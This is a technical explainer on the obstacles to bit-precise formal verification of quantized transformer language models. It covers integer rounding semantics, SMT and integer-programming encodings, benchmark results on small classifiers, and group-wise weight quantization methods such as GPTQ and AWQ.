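# Obstacles to bit-precise verification of quantized transformer language models

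## What exact verification of a quantized language model requires

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Most work in the field is about an idealized network that computes with real numbers of unlimited precision. Bit-precise verification instead covers the network that a device runs, including every rounding step. The difference matters because engineers routinely quantize networks before deploying them, which means storing or computing the numbers with few bits, often eight or fewer, to save memory and energy.

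Bit-precise verification works for small networks. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner gave the first complete method for networks quantized to several bits and applied it to a handwritten-digit classifier with 890 neurons. At 8 bits, the median check took 3 hours and 41 minutes. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended verification to digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 512 units. With a limit of half an hour per image, they proved 88% of the test images safe from misclassification when each pixel could change by at most 4 brightness levels. When each pixel could change by up to 8 levels, 82% of the cases ran out of time.

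A verifier can prove a small quantized classifier correct to the last bit, but nothing comparable seems to exist for a quantized transformer language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. The larger size of language models is only part of the reason.

### What a transformer computes, and what quantization changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out the definitions. The part of a block that connects one position in the text with others is the attention head. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query q, and the vectors at the current and earlier positions by two more matrices to get keys k_i and values v_i. Then:

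- The score of position i is a_i = (q · k_i)/√n, where n is the length of a key.
- Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j).
- The output of the head is the weighted sum Σ_i p_i v_i.

The block adds the combined output of its heads to the vector it started from. A small feed-forward network, made of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function in between, then processes each position separately. Normalization steps along the way rescale the vectors to control their size. After the last block, a final layer produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the simplest selection rule picks the token with the largest number. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

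Quantization replaces a model's real numbers with integers. In the scheme that Huang and colleagues model, a real number r becomes the integer q = round(r/s + z), and s(q − z) approximates r. The scale s is the size of one integer step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents 0. With s = 0.05 and z = 0, a weight of 0.437 becomes 9, which represents 0.45.

Multiplying and adding such integers yields a sum too wide for 8 bits, so the network has to reduce it to 8 bits again, a step called requantization. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a quantized layer as three operations: take a weighted sum, divide it by a power of two and round down, then clip the result to the allowed range. A digit classifier needs little more than this, but a transformer also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, and someone has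 to define how those work on integers.

### The question, and the arithmetic it refers to

The standard verification question is whether a network f satisfies P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for every x, where P is a precondition on the input and Q is a postcondition on the output. A verifier either proves that it does or finds a counterexample, an x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) illustrates this with the field's oldest benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five input measurements and five possible advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and closing in.

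In the most common property, robustness, P restricts x to a small neighborhood of a known image and Q requires the same label throughout. The same format can also express comparisons between two runs. Giacobbe and colleagues bounded how much a network's predicted math score could change between two students who differ only in gender. The tightest bound was 15 points for the 10-bit version of the network and 22 points for the 6-bit version, although their average test errors were nearly the same.

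Trained weights define a function only once an arithmetic is chosen for evaluating them, a choice that Henzinger and colleagues call an interpretation. The real-valued interpretation rounds nothing. A floating-point interpretation rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double, an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). An integer interpretation computes the layer with the sum, shift and clip recipe above. The number of bits alone does not determine an interpretation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) includes the rounding and overflow rules, as well as the widths, in its definition of a finite-width arithmetic.

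A single neuron is enough to show that the choice can reverse a verdict. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be integers from 0 to 15, and let the output be

clip(floor((3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1)/4), 0, 15).

The property to prove is that the output is positive whenever 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1 > 0. This is true over the reals, where the neuron does not round, because a quarter of a positive number is positive. It is false over the integers, because at (2, 2) the sum is 3, and a quarter of 3 is 0.75, which rounds down to 0.

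| Input (x1, x2) | Sum | Real-valued output | Rounding down | Rounding to nearest (halves up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 256 possible inputs, 171 satisfy the precondition, and 16 of those violate the property. If the hardware rounds to the nearest integer instead of rounding down, (2, 2) is no longer a counterexample and only 6 violations remain. Conversely, "If the sum is below 4, the output is 0" is true of the integer neuron that rounds down but false of the real-valued one. A proof or refutation over the reals therefore doesn't establish whether a property holds over the integers.

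Trained networks show the same effect. Giacobbe and colleagues compared real-valued verdicts with bit-precise ones on 244 digit images. For the 6-bit network, the real-valued analysis missed an attack on 25.0% of the images and reported a nonexistent weakness on another 3.3%. The 25.0% figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the 6-bit network labeled only 73.4% of the unperturbed images correctly, which ordinary testing would have exposed. The 10-bit network is better evidence because it was as accurate as the original, yet the real-valued verdict was still wrong on 0.8% of the images. Adding bits does not reliably help, since some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

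### What counts as a proof

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Many practical tools give up completeness for speed by using relaxation, which replaces an operation that is hard to analyze with simpler upper and lower bounds.

For the neuron, suppose a verifier uses only the fact that floor(t) is greater than t − 1 and at most t, without requiring the result to be an integer. It then can't prove that a sum of at least 4 guarantees an output of at least 1, although this is true, because it has to allow for an output of 0.5 when the sum is exactly 4. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) report in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that such false alarms are frequent for transformers, and trace them to the bounds that existing transformer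 verifiers rely on.

A verifier's soundness is always relative to an interpretation of the network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the floating-point operations on the machine that runs them. Verifiers that were sound for the real-valued networks failed to bound the deployed networks' behavior.

Testing, by contrast, runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the results. Twenty different allowed inputs, picked at random, would miss all 16 of the neuron's violations about one time in eight. Sampling is unnecessary here because trying all 256 inputs is itself a proof, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes infeasible for larger input spaces. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit image may move by one brightness level in either direction, there are about 10^374 images to try. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, there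 are about 10^518 prompts of 100 tokens. A directed search for failures does better than random sampling, but it can also miss failures that exist. On the 7-bit digit classifier, the gradient-based attack that Giacobbe and colleagues tried found nothing for about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

A newer kind of proof is easily confused with verification. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a cryptographic system that proves, bit for bit, that a particular quantized model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Applied to the neuron, it would certify that the inputs (5, 1) gave the output 3. This guards against a dishonest server but has no bearing on the inputs (2, 2), and even a million such certificates would not rule out a bad answer to the next prompt.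 Verification in the sense used here, which Alsmann and colleagues call static verification, covers every allowed input before anyone submits one.

### Three requirements

A bit-precise proof about a language model requires one fixed integer function, a formula that a solver can decide, and a property that someone can write down.

Exact verification requires the model to compute **one fixed integer function**. If the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs, there is no single f for the property P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Solberg notes that the results of ordinary floating-point inference change with the multiplication routine, the number of requests a server handles together, and the order of additions. Storing the weights as small integers does not fix this if the machine converts them back to floating point before using them.

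The solution is to define the entire model on integers, including softmax and normalization, and by late 2026 this had become possible for large models. Solberg does it for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 blocks, and for two models of the later Qwen3 family. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes detllm, a program that runs the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model entirely in integers and produces identical outputs on two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors.

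Making the computation exact worsens the model's predictions. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the 16-bit floating-point original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Solberg's function is also partial, meaning that it has no defined output for an input that drives some intermediate value out of its permitted range. This is tolerable for certifying single runs, since the prover can decline to certify a run where this happens. A proof over all prompts would have to show that no allowed prompt does this, or define the output for prompts that do.

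**The verifier needs a formula that a solver can decide in practice.** The formula has to express the integer function and the property as constraints. The digit classifier had 890 neurons, and verifying it took hours per image. Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 feed-forward units in each of its 64 blocks, and it computes them at every position in the text.

The solver must also handle products of two unknowns, because the query and the key in an attention score both depend on the input, whereas a classifier only multiplies unknowns by known weights. The attempts so far have simplified the problem. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) formulates robustness exactly, but over real numbers and for a transformer that uses a function called sparsemax instead of softmax. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check claims about small circuits extracted from a transformer, and explicitly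 does not aim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

**Exact verification requires a property that somebody can write down.** Even for image classifiers, nobody can fully specify correctness. Bollig points out that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Robustness serves as a substitute because it can be defined using only distances and labels. The precondition, which sets the inputs the property covers, is also hard to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that it should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation, and that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set. The usual workaround is to draw small regions around the training examples.

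For images, such a region has a natural meaning, since making a pixel slightly brighter leaves the picture essentially the same. In text, replacing one token with another can preserve the meaning of a sentence or reverse it, and the numerical distance between the tokens' vectors is at best a rough guide to which will happen. Bollig's questions for future research include what a useful specification for transformers might look like. Some candidates already fit the format, such as the requirement that a particular token never comes next after any prompt of a given form. The requirement that an answer be truthful does not fit it, and a faster solver would not help.

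## How small quantized networks are verified exactly

An exact verifier for a quantized classifier searches for a counterexample to the property being checked. It collects constraints requiring that the input is allowed, that every neuron follows the network's exact arithmetic, and that the output violates the property. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved.

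Researchers have written these constraints in two main ways: as operations on bits, and as linear inequalities between integers.

### Describing the bits

Giacobbe and colleagues use bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. Formulas over bit-vectors can include addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons that work as they do on a processor. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can decide whether such a formula has a solution.

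Take the neuron from the previous section, clip(floor((3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1)/4), 0, 15), with inputs from 0 to 15. Its formula has one line for each step of the arithmetic:

- Sum: s = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1.
- Shift and round: y is s shifted two bits to the right, which divides s by 4 and rounds down.
- Clip: z is 0 if y is negative, 15 if y is above 15, and y otherwise.

To test whether a positive sum guarantees a positive output, the verifier adds the constraints s > 0 and z = 0. The solver finds a solution, such as x1 = x2 = 2, so the guarantee fails. Replacing s > 0 with s ≥ 4 leaves no solution, which proves that a sum of at least 4 always gives an output of at least 1. The formula for a whole network repeats these lines for every neuron and feeds the outputs of one layer into the next.

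The rounding rule in the formula is easy to get slightly wrong. Giacobbe and colleagues define the step as rounding toward zero but encode it as a right shift, which rounds down. Dividing −5 by 4, for example, gives −1 under the definition but −2 under the shift. Their networks add a constant after this step, so the difference can reach the output. They also say the hardware uses a shift, so the formula probably matches the device better than the written definition does.

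Solving the formula is much harder than writing it. When quicker methods fail, the solver uses bit-blasting, which replaces every bit with a true-or-false variable and every addition or multiplication with a circuit of logic gates. The shape of the circuit greatly affects how hard the formula is to solve. Hardware adds the products in a weighted sum one at a time, so the natural formula for a neuron with 784 inputs is a chain of 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues rearranged the chain into a balanced tree, which adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on for 10 levels. The rearrangement doesn't change the result, because the additions are on integers and each sum has enough bits to rule out overflow.

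With the chain, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and exceeded the 16-hour limit at every larger width. With the tree, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits, and its time roughly doubled with each additional bit, reaching 8 hours 58 minutes at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed on the 6-bit network with either arrangement.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, who also proved a theorem about the problem's worst-case difficulty, shrank the formula before solving it. They start with interval analysis, which works out the range of every number in the network from the ranges of the inputs. In the example neuron, s lies between −29 and 46, so y lies between −8 and 11. This permits two simplifications:

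- The verifier can delete the upper clip, because y never exceeds 15. Henzinger and colleagues call this removing a dead branch.
- It can store s in fewer bits. A general rule for sums of two products of 4-bit numbers reserves 10 bits, but 7 are enough for this range.

They also remove redundant multiplications. If another neuron multiplies x1 by 6, the formula can reuse the existing 3·x1, shifted left by one bit. Low-bit networks have many such redundancies, since any two 8-bit weights have about a 0.4% chance of being equal.

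Of these ideas, removing dead branches helped by far the most. With everything switched on, the tool settled 318 of 391 digit images. It settled 316 without the removal of redundant multiplications, 315 without the minimal bit-widths, and only 88 without the removal of dead branches. The solver benefits far more from fewer cases than from shorter numbers. Some of the progress since Giacobbe and colleagues also came from better general-purpose software. A newer program for the bit-blasted formulas raised the number of images settled with the older encoding from 63 to 115.

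Bit-level methods can also start from a network's source code. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) treat the network as an ordinary program and add the property to be verified as an assertion that must never fail. They replace curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with lookup tables, which can list the output for every input because a number with few bits has few possible values.

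### Writing the same neuron as inequalities

Integer linear programming asks for integers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The weighted sum s is already linear. Rounding down is not a linear operation, but an integer y equals floor(s/4) exactly when

4y ≤ s ≤ 4y + 3.

At (2, 2), where s = 3, only y = 0 satisfies both inequalities. The inequalities lose no information because y must be an integer. If the hardware rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded up, they become 4y − 2 ≤ s ≤ 4y + 1.

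Clipping needs a choice between two cases, and a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 makes it. For the lower clip of the example neuron, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y + 8b, z ≤ 11(1 − b).

If b = 0, the constraints force z = y, which is possible only when y is at least 0. If b = 1, they force z = 0, which is possible only when y is at most 0. The constants 8 and 11 come from the range of y. Because of that range, this neuron doesn't need an upper clip, which would require a second variable like b.

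A solver for these problems first ignores the requirement that the variables be integers, which leaves a much easier problem over the real numbers. If the easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has a solution with, say, b = 0.4, the solver splits the problem into one case with b = 0 and another with b = 1. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every such variable.

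*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to encode quantized networks with several bits this way. Its tool, also named QVIP, handles both rounding and clipping by using a 0/1 variable for each value that a neuron can output and requiring exactly one of each neuron's variables to be 1. A 6-bit neuron therefore needs 64 variables. The example neuron would need 16, or 12 after interval analysis.

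QVIP, which uses linear programming, was about a hundred times faster than the bit-vector tool on cases that both could solve. On a 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, where each pixel could change by 2 brightness levels, a single-threaded QVIP settled 86% of the cases within two hours and the bit-vector tool settled 6%. These results contradict the expectation of Henzinger and colleagues that linear programming would do badly on quantized networks because rounding breaks the activation function into a huge number of flat steps.

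Huang and colleagues dropped the variable for each output value. They encoded rounding with the two inequalities and used 0/1 variables only for clipping. They also modeled quantization in the PyTorch software library, which can rescale a sum by any real number instead of a power of two. On networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with a radius of 4 levels and a five-minute limit, QVIP timed out on all 100 images and the new encoding timed out on 7. The comparison is rough because the two tools support different quantization schemes, so the networks had different weights.

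Their full tool tries faster methods before the exact one. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients and computes bounds on every neuron. On their largest network, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, the exact encoding alone timed out on 97 of 100 images at radius 4. Adding the bounds cut the timeouts to 16, and adding the gradient search cut them to 15. Most of the success at this size therefore depends on bounds that are sound but not complete. Running 20 threads in parallel improved results by less than 10%.

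Both integer-programming tools rely on Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in floating point and allows tiny constraint violations. This can introduce errors even when the encoding is exact. Bit-vector solvers don't have this source of error.

### More bits can make a network less robust

An exact verifier can show how robustness changes with the number of bits, which ordinary testing measures poorly. A quantized network may not approach its real-valued original steadily as bits are added, because rounding can raise a value at one precision and lower it at the next. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. A classifier that outputs "yes" for scores above 0.3 would therefore output yes, no and yes. They use this effect to build a small network that is robust with one or three fractional bits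 but vulnerable to attack with two.

They then looked for the effect in a trained digit classifier, which they quantized to each width from 6 to 10 bits without retraining. They checked 300 images, allowing each pixel to change by 1 level in the first 200 and by 2 levels in the rest. Of the 244 images that every method finished, the network classified 69.7% robustly at 6 bits, 86.5% at 7 bits, 88.9% at 8 bits, and 91.4% at both 9 and 10 bits.

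Individual images did not all follow the steady improvement that these totals suggest. Some became vulnerable as bits were added, as mentioned earlier, and others had a successful attack at 7 bits and none at 8. Giacobbe and colleagues do not count the reversals between bit-widths, so the experiment shows that reversals happen in practice but not how often. Because they can happen, a proof for one quantized version cannot serve as a proof for another.

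Training can change how the number of bits affects verification. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks for QVIP with rounding simulated, so that the weights could adapt to it. Networks with more bits were then clearly more robust, though about equally accurate, and were often easier to verify. With hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and a radius of 4, QVIP settled 45% of the cases at 4 bits, 24% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits. The hardest cases lie near the point where a network stops being robust, and the extra bits had moved that point further away.

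### The sizes reached so far

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to faulty memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the neighboring rows, and flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same for every image in a region when an attacker flips a few bits of any single stored parameter. It first treats the attacked parameter as an unknown number within a range and bounds the outputs. For parameters where these bounds are inconclusive, it builds an exact program with a 0/1 variable for each possible corrupted value.

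BFAVerifier models the stored weights exactly, but not the arithmetic. Its networks convert the weights back to floating point before using them, and the exact program ignores rounding in the computation that follows. It therefore addresses a new question but does not extend bit-precise verification to larger networks.

The table lists the largest or deepest networks that these tools handled. The notation 784-64-32-10 means 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. The radius is how many brightness levels each pixel may change by, and a case is settled if it ended in a proof or a counterexample.

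| Tool | Network | Bits | Radius | Cases settled | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 784-64-32-10 | 10 | 1 or 2 | at least 244 of 300 | median 8 h 58 min |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | convolutional, 2,238 neurons | 6 | not reported | 99% proved robust | median 3 h 39 min |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 784-64-32-10 | 6 | 4 | 54 of 97 | median 5 s (all radii) |
| QVIP, by Zhang and colleagues | 784-64-32-10 | 6 | 4 | 12 of 49 | mean 16 min |
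| QVIP, by Zhang and colleagues | 784-64-32-10 | 10 | 30 | 47 of 47 | mean 9 min |
| Huang and colleagues | 784-512-512-10 | 8 | 4 | 89 of 100 | limit 30 min |
| BFAVerifier, by Zhang and colleagues | five hidden layers of 100 | 4 and 8, weights only | 0 to 4 | 306 of 360 | limit 1 h |

The networks are even smaller than their neuron counts suggest. Of the first classifier's 890 neurons, 784 are input pixels, and only the other 106 compute anything. The network with two layers of 512 neurons has 1,034 neurons that compute.

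The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the networks, machines and time limits differ. It is uncertain whether the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues beat QVIP at radius 4, although the table suggests it did. Henzinger and colleagues describe their network as 784-64-32-10, but Zhang and colleagues list the same published benchmark as 784-64-10. On a 784-64-32-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, the bit-vector tool settled 42% of the cases at radius 1 and none at radius 3 or 4.

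A larger radius also does not always make verification harder, because counterexamples can become easy to find. On the 6-bit version of that network, QVIP settled 96% of the cases at radius 2, 4% at radius 6 and 74% at radius 30. On the 784-64-10 network, no image was robust at radius 30.

### What the encodings rely on, and what a transformer lacks

Because a classifier's weights are constant, its sums are linear, and a bit-vector solver can replace multiplications with a few shifts and additions. A transformer computes the same kind of sums for its queries, keys and values, and in its feed-forward layers. Inside attention, however, neither factor is constant in the score q · k or in the weighted values p_i v_i. The inequalities for rounding still apply there, but the sum s is no longer linear. BFAVerifier can multiply an unknown weight by an unknown input because the weight has few possible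 values. Flipping a single bit in an 8-bit weight, for example, can produce only 8 different values.

The encodings also need each sum to have a scale that stays the same for every input. Scales can differ within a layer, and in the networks of Huang and colleagues, each output neuron can have its own weight scale. A transformer can meet this requirement, depending on how its developers quantize it. A format that uses several scales within one sum requires more rounding steps or a more complicated formula, and a format that computes scales from the input makes them additional unknowns.

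After each sum, a classifier applies a function of one number that rises in steps. Rounding and clipping produce such steps, and lookup tables extend the method to any other function of one low-bit number, which would include the activation function in a transformer's feed-forward layers. However, each output of softmax or normalization depends on a whole row of numbers, and a table with an entry for every possible row would be too large to build.

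A digit classifier always receives 784 pixels, so one formula describes it completely, but a language model has no fixed input size. A verifier can build a separate formula for each prompt length, but a proof for 100 tokens does not cover 101. The allowed inputs are also harder to encode. A range of brightness levels takes two inequalities per pixel, while a free choice of token, written in the style of QVIP, takes a 0/1 variable for every vocabulary entry at each position. For a vocabulary of 152,064 and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is about 15 million variables before the first layer is encoded.

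Interval analysis works best when the inputs vary only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found that it eliminated fewer of QVIP's variables as the perturbation radius grew. Replacing one token with another changes the entire vector at that position, so the ranges may be wide from the start.

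## Group-wise and mixed-precision weights

In the classifiers of the previous section, all the products in a sum shared one scale, so the network could add them as integers. Most quantized language models store their weights as small integers with a separate scale for every few dozen, and the program that runs the model converts the weights back to floating point before multiplying.

Weight-only quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits but keeps the multiplications in 16-bit floating point. This can speed up text generation, because the processor has to read the weights from memory to generate a token but does very little arithmetic with each weight. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that a 7-billion-parameter model generating text on a gaming graphics card needs about one arithmetic operation per byte read, while the card could perform 165. Shrinking the weights from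 16 bits to 4 therefore allows up to four times the speed.

### Choosing the integers

Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of its scale severely degrades large models at 3 bits. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that this rounding raised the perplexity of OPT-175B, an older open model, from 8.34 to about 7,300. The paper's method, also called GPTQ, reached 8.68 at 3 bits.

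GPTQ works on one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weights and X the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes some sample text, the calibration data. GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖².

It rounds the columns of W one after another. Each time it rounds a weight w_q, it corrects every weight w_j in the same row that it has not yet rounded by adding

δ_j = −(w_q − round(w_q)) · [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq, where H = 2XXᵀ.

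H contains the second derivatives of the error, which depend on how strongly the inputs vary together. For example, the weights might be 0.44 and 0.33, with a scale of 0.1 and two inputs that have mean 0, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Rounding 0.44 to 0.4 lowers the first weight by 0.04. Since the second input tends to rise with the first, GPTQ adds 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the second weight, which becomes 0.362 and rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. The second weight is now further from its original value, but the squared error of the output is less than half of what plain rounding gives.

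An earlier method used the same correction but chose the best quantization order separately for each row, which was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues noticed that on large layers any fixed order does nearly as well, so all rows can share one order and one inverse matrix. GPTQ quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on one graphics processor, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens as calibration data.

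AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter much more than the rest. On OPT-6.7B, plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When Lin and colleagues kept the 1% of input channels with the largest activations in 16 bits, the perplexity fell to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights instead barely helped (22.37).

Storing two number formats in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by rescaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by some s > 1 before rounding and divides the matching activation x by s, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. If Δ is the scale and r the rounding error in steps, the error in the output goes from Δ·r·x to Δ′·r·x/s, where Δ′ is the scale after the change. As long as the group's largest weight stays the same, so does the scale, and the error shrinks by a factor of s. Doubling the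 top 1% of channels brought the perplexity down to 11.92. Quadrupling them was slightly worse, at 12.36, because it enlarged the scale in about a fifth of the cases and so coarsened the neighboring weights. AWQ therefore chooses the factors for all channels together, by minimizing

‖Q(W·diag(s)) · (diag(s)⁻¹·X) − WX‖ with s = s_X^α.

Here Q is the rounding step, s_X is the average size of each channel's activations, and α is a single number between 0 and 1, which AWQ finds by trying a grid of values.

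GPTQ and AWQ change only the integers and scales in the finished model, so neither makes the verifier's formula harder. But both minimize error on calibration text, which doesn't limit the error on other prompts. A property proved for the original model therefore can't be extended to the quantized one by adding a tolerance. Lin and colleagues tested quantized versions of OPT-6.7B on company emails. Calibrating on biomedical abstracts instead of emails raised perplexity by 4.9 with GPTQ and 0.5 with AWQ.

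### What developers use in 2026

GPTQ and AWQ are still competitive. *QDA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) compared public methods for 4-bit weights on recent reasoning models. GPTQ was the most accurate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AWQ on Qwen3.8-27B, and the newer ParoQuant on Qwen3.5-9B. The ranking also depends on the number of bits. On Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ beat GPTQ by 5.1 percentage points at 4 bits but trailed it by 12.3 points at 3 bits.

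Much of the newer work keeps the file format and improves the choice of integers. *GPTQ-2D* (2026) describes a more accurate rounding method that also accounts for what happens after the layer and needs about as much computation as GPTQ. *GSQ* (2026) learns better roundings for files that are already quantized. On a 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B, this raised the average benchmark score from 50.0 to 56.3, compared with 65.2 for the unquantized model.

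Many people who run models on their own computers use the program llama.cpp and its GGUF files. The main family of llama.cpp formats, the K-quants, has two levels of scales (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Each small group of weights has a low-precision scale, which is a multiple of a scale for a block of 256 weights.

Data centers increasingly use MXFP4 and NVFP4, which recent graphics processors can multiply directly. Both formats store each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, which can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of number formats, points out that the same 4-bit codes can stand for different weights because the two formats use different scales.

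| Format | Weights per scale | Scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integers, common with GPTQ and AWQ | often 128 | 16-bit floating point | about 4.15 |
| 4-bit K-quant | 32 | small integer times a floating-point scale for 256 weights | about 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit floating point, times one scale for the whole matrix | 4.5 |

GPTQ does not always outperform plain rounding in these formats. *OSFP4* (2026) reports that when both the weights and activations of Gemma-4-31B were quantized to NVFP4, GPTQ preserved 98.4% of the original model's average score and plain rounding preserved 98.9%. When only the weights were quantized, GPTQ preserved 99.5% and plain rounding 98.9%.

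### Several scales in one sum

With a single scale of 0.1, the four weights 0.7, −0.33, 0.1 and 0.02 become the integers 7, −3, 1 and 0, so the last weight rounds to 0. If the last two weights form a second group with its own scale of 0.03, they become 3 and 1, and the first two stay at 7 and −3.

Now let the inputs be 2, 1, 4 and 5. The true result is 1.57. The single scale gives 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. With two groups, the integer sums are A1 = 7·2 − 3·1 = 11 and A2 = 3·4 + 1·5 = 17, and the result is

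0.1·A1 + 0.03·A2 = 1.1 + 0.51 = 1.61,

which is closer. But A1 + A2 = 28 has no meaning, because the two sums count in different units. A program has to apply the scales inside the sum, once per group, and cannot keep a single integer accumulator and rescale it at the end. The longest sums in Qwen2.5-32B have 27,648 terms, which makes 216 groups of 128.

Formats with one scale per sum avoid this. *Quasar* (Huang and Wen, 2026) runs language models with 8-bit weights and activations, adds up all the products in a 32-bit integer, and then multiplies the sum by the scales once. But it still converts the result back to 16-bit floating point for softmax and normalization.

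It is tempting to conclude that group-wise scales rule out an exact integer encoding, but they don't. In the example, both scales are multiples of 0.01, so the result is 10·A1 + 3·A2 = 161 hundredths, a single integer. The same trick works for real models. Every finite number in the standard 16-bit format (half precision) is a whole multiple of 2^−24. Half precision stores 0.1 as 1,677,312 × 2^−24 and 0.03 as 503,296 × 2^−24, so the exact sum is

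1,677,312·11 + 503,296·17 = 27,006,464 units of 2^−24, or about 1.6097.

The scales are constants, so the sum is still linear in the inputs, but it is very wide. If the activations are also in half precision, the products are multiples of 2^−48, and with 4-bit weights a sum of 27,648 products needs 99 bits in the worst case. Bit-vector solvers accept numbers of any width, but Giacobbe and colleagues found that solving time roughly doubled with each added bit between 6 and 10. Actual scales are far below the largest possible value, so interval analysis would remove many of the 99 bits, but probably not enough to make the problem easy.

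A more serious objection is that the usual kernels, the routines that carry out a model's operations on the hardware, do not compute this sum. They first convert each weight back to a 16-bit number, and this conversion rounds. The weight 0.7 is stored as the integer 7 with the scale 1,638 × 2^−14, so its exact value is 11,466 × 2^−14. Half precision keeps only 11 significant bits, so the kernel rounds this to 11,464 × 2^−14. The additions that follow can also round, and their order varies between kernels. A proof about the wide-integer sum would therefore be exact, but it would not apply to the function that the deployed model computes.

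MXFP4 narrows this gap because its scales are powers of two. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) expresses every number in a row as an integer multiple of half the row's smallest scale. The dot product of two such rows is then Σ a_k·b_k times a power of two, where a_k and b_k are those integers. Graphics processors typically add these products in 32-bit floating point, which represents all integers up to 2^24 exactly. If Σ|a_k·b_k| is below 2^24 and the scales are not extreme, no partial sum needs rounding, so the floating-point result equals the integer result in any order of addition.

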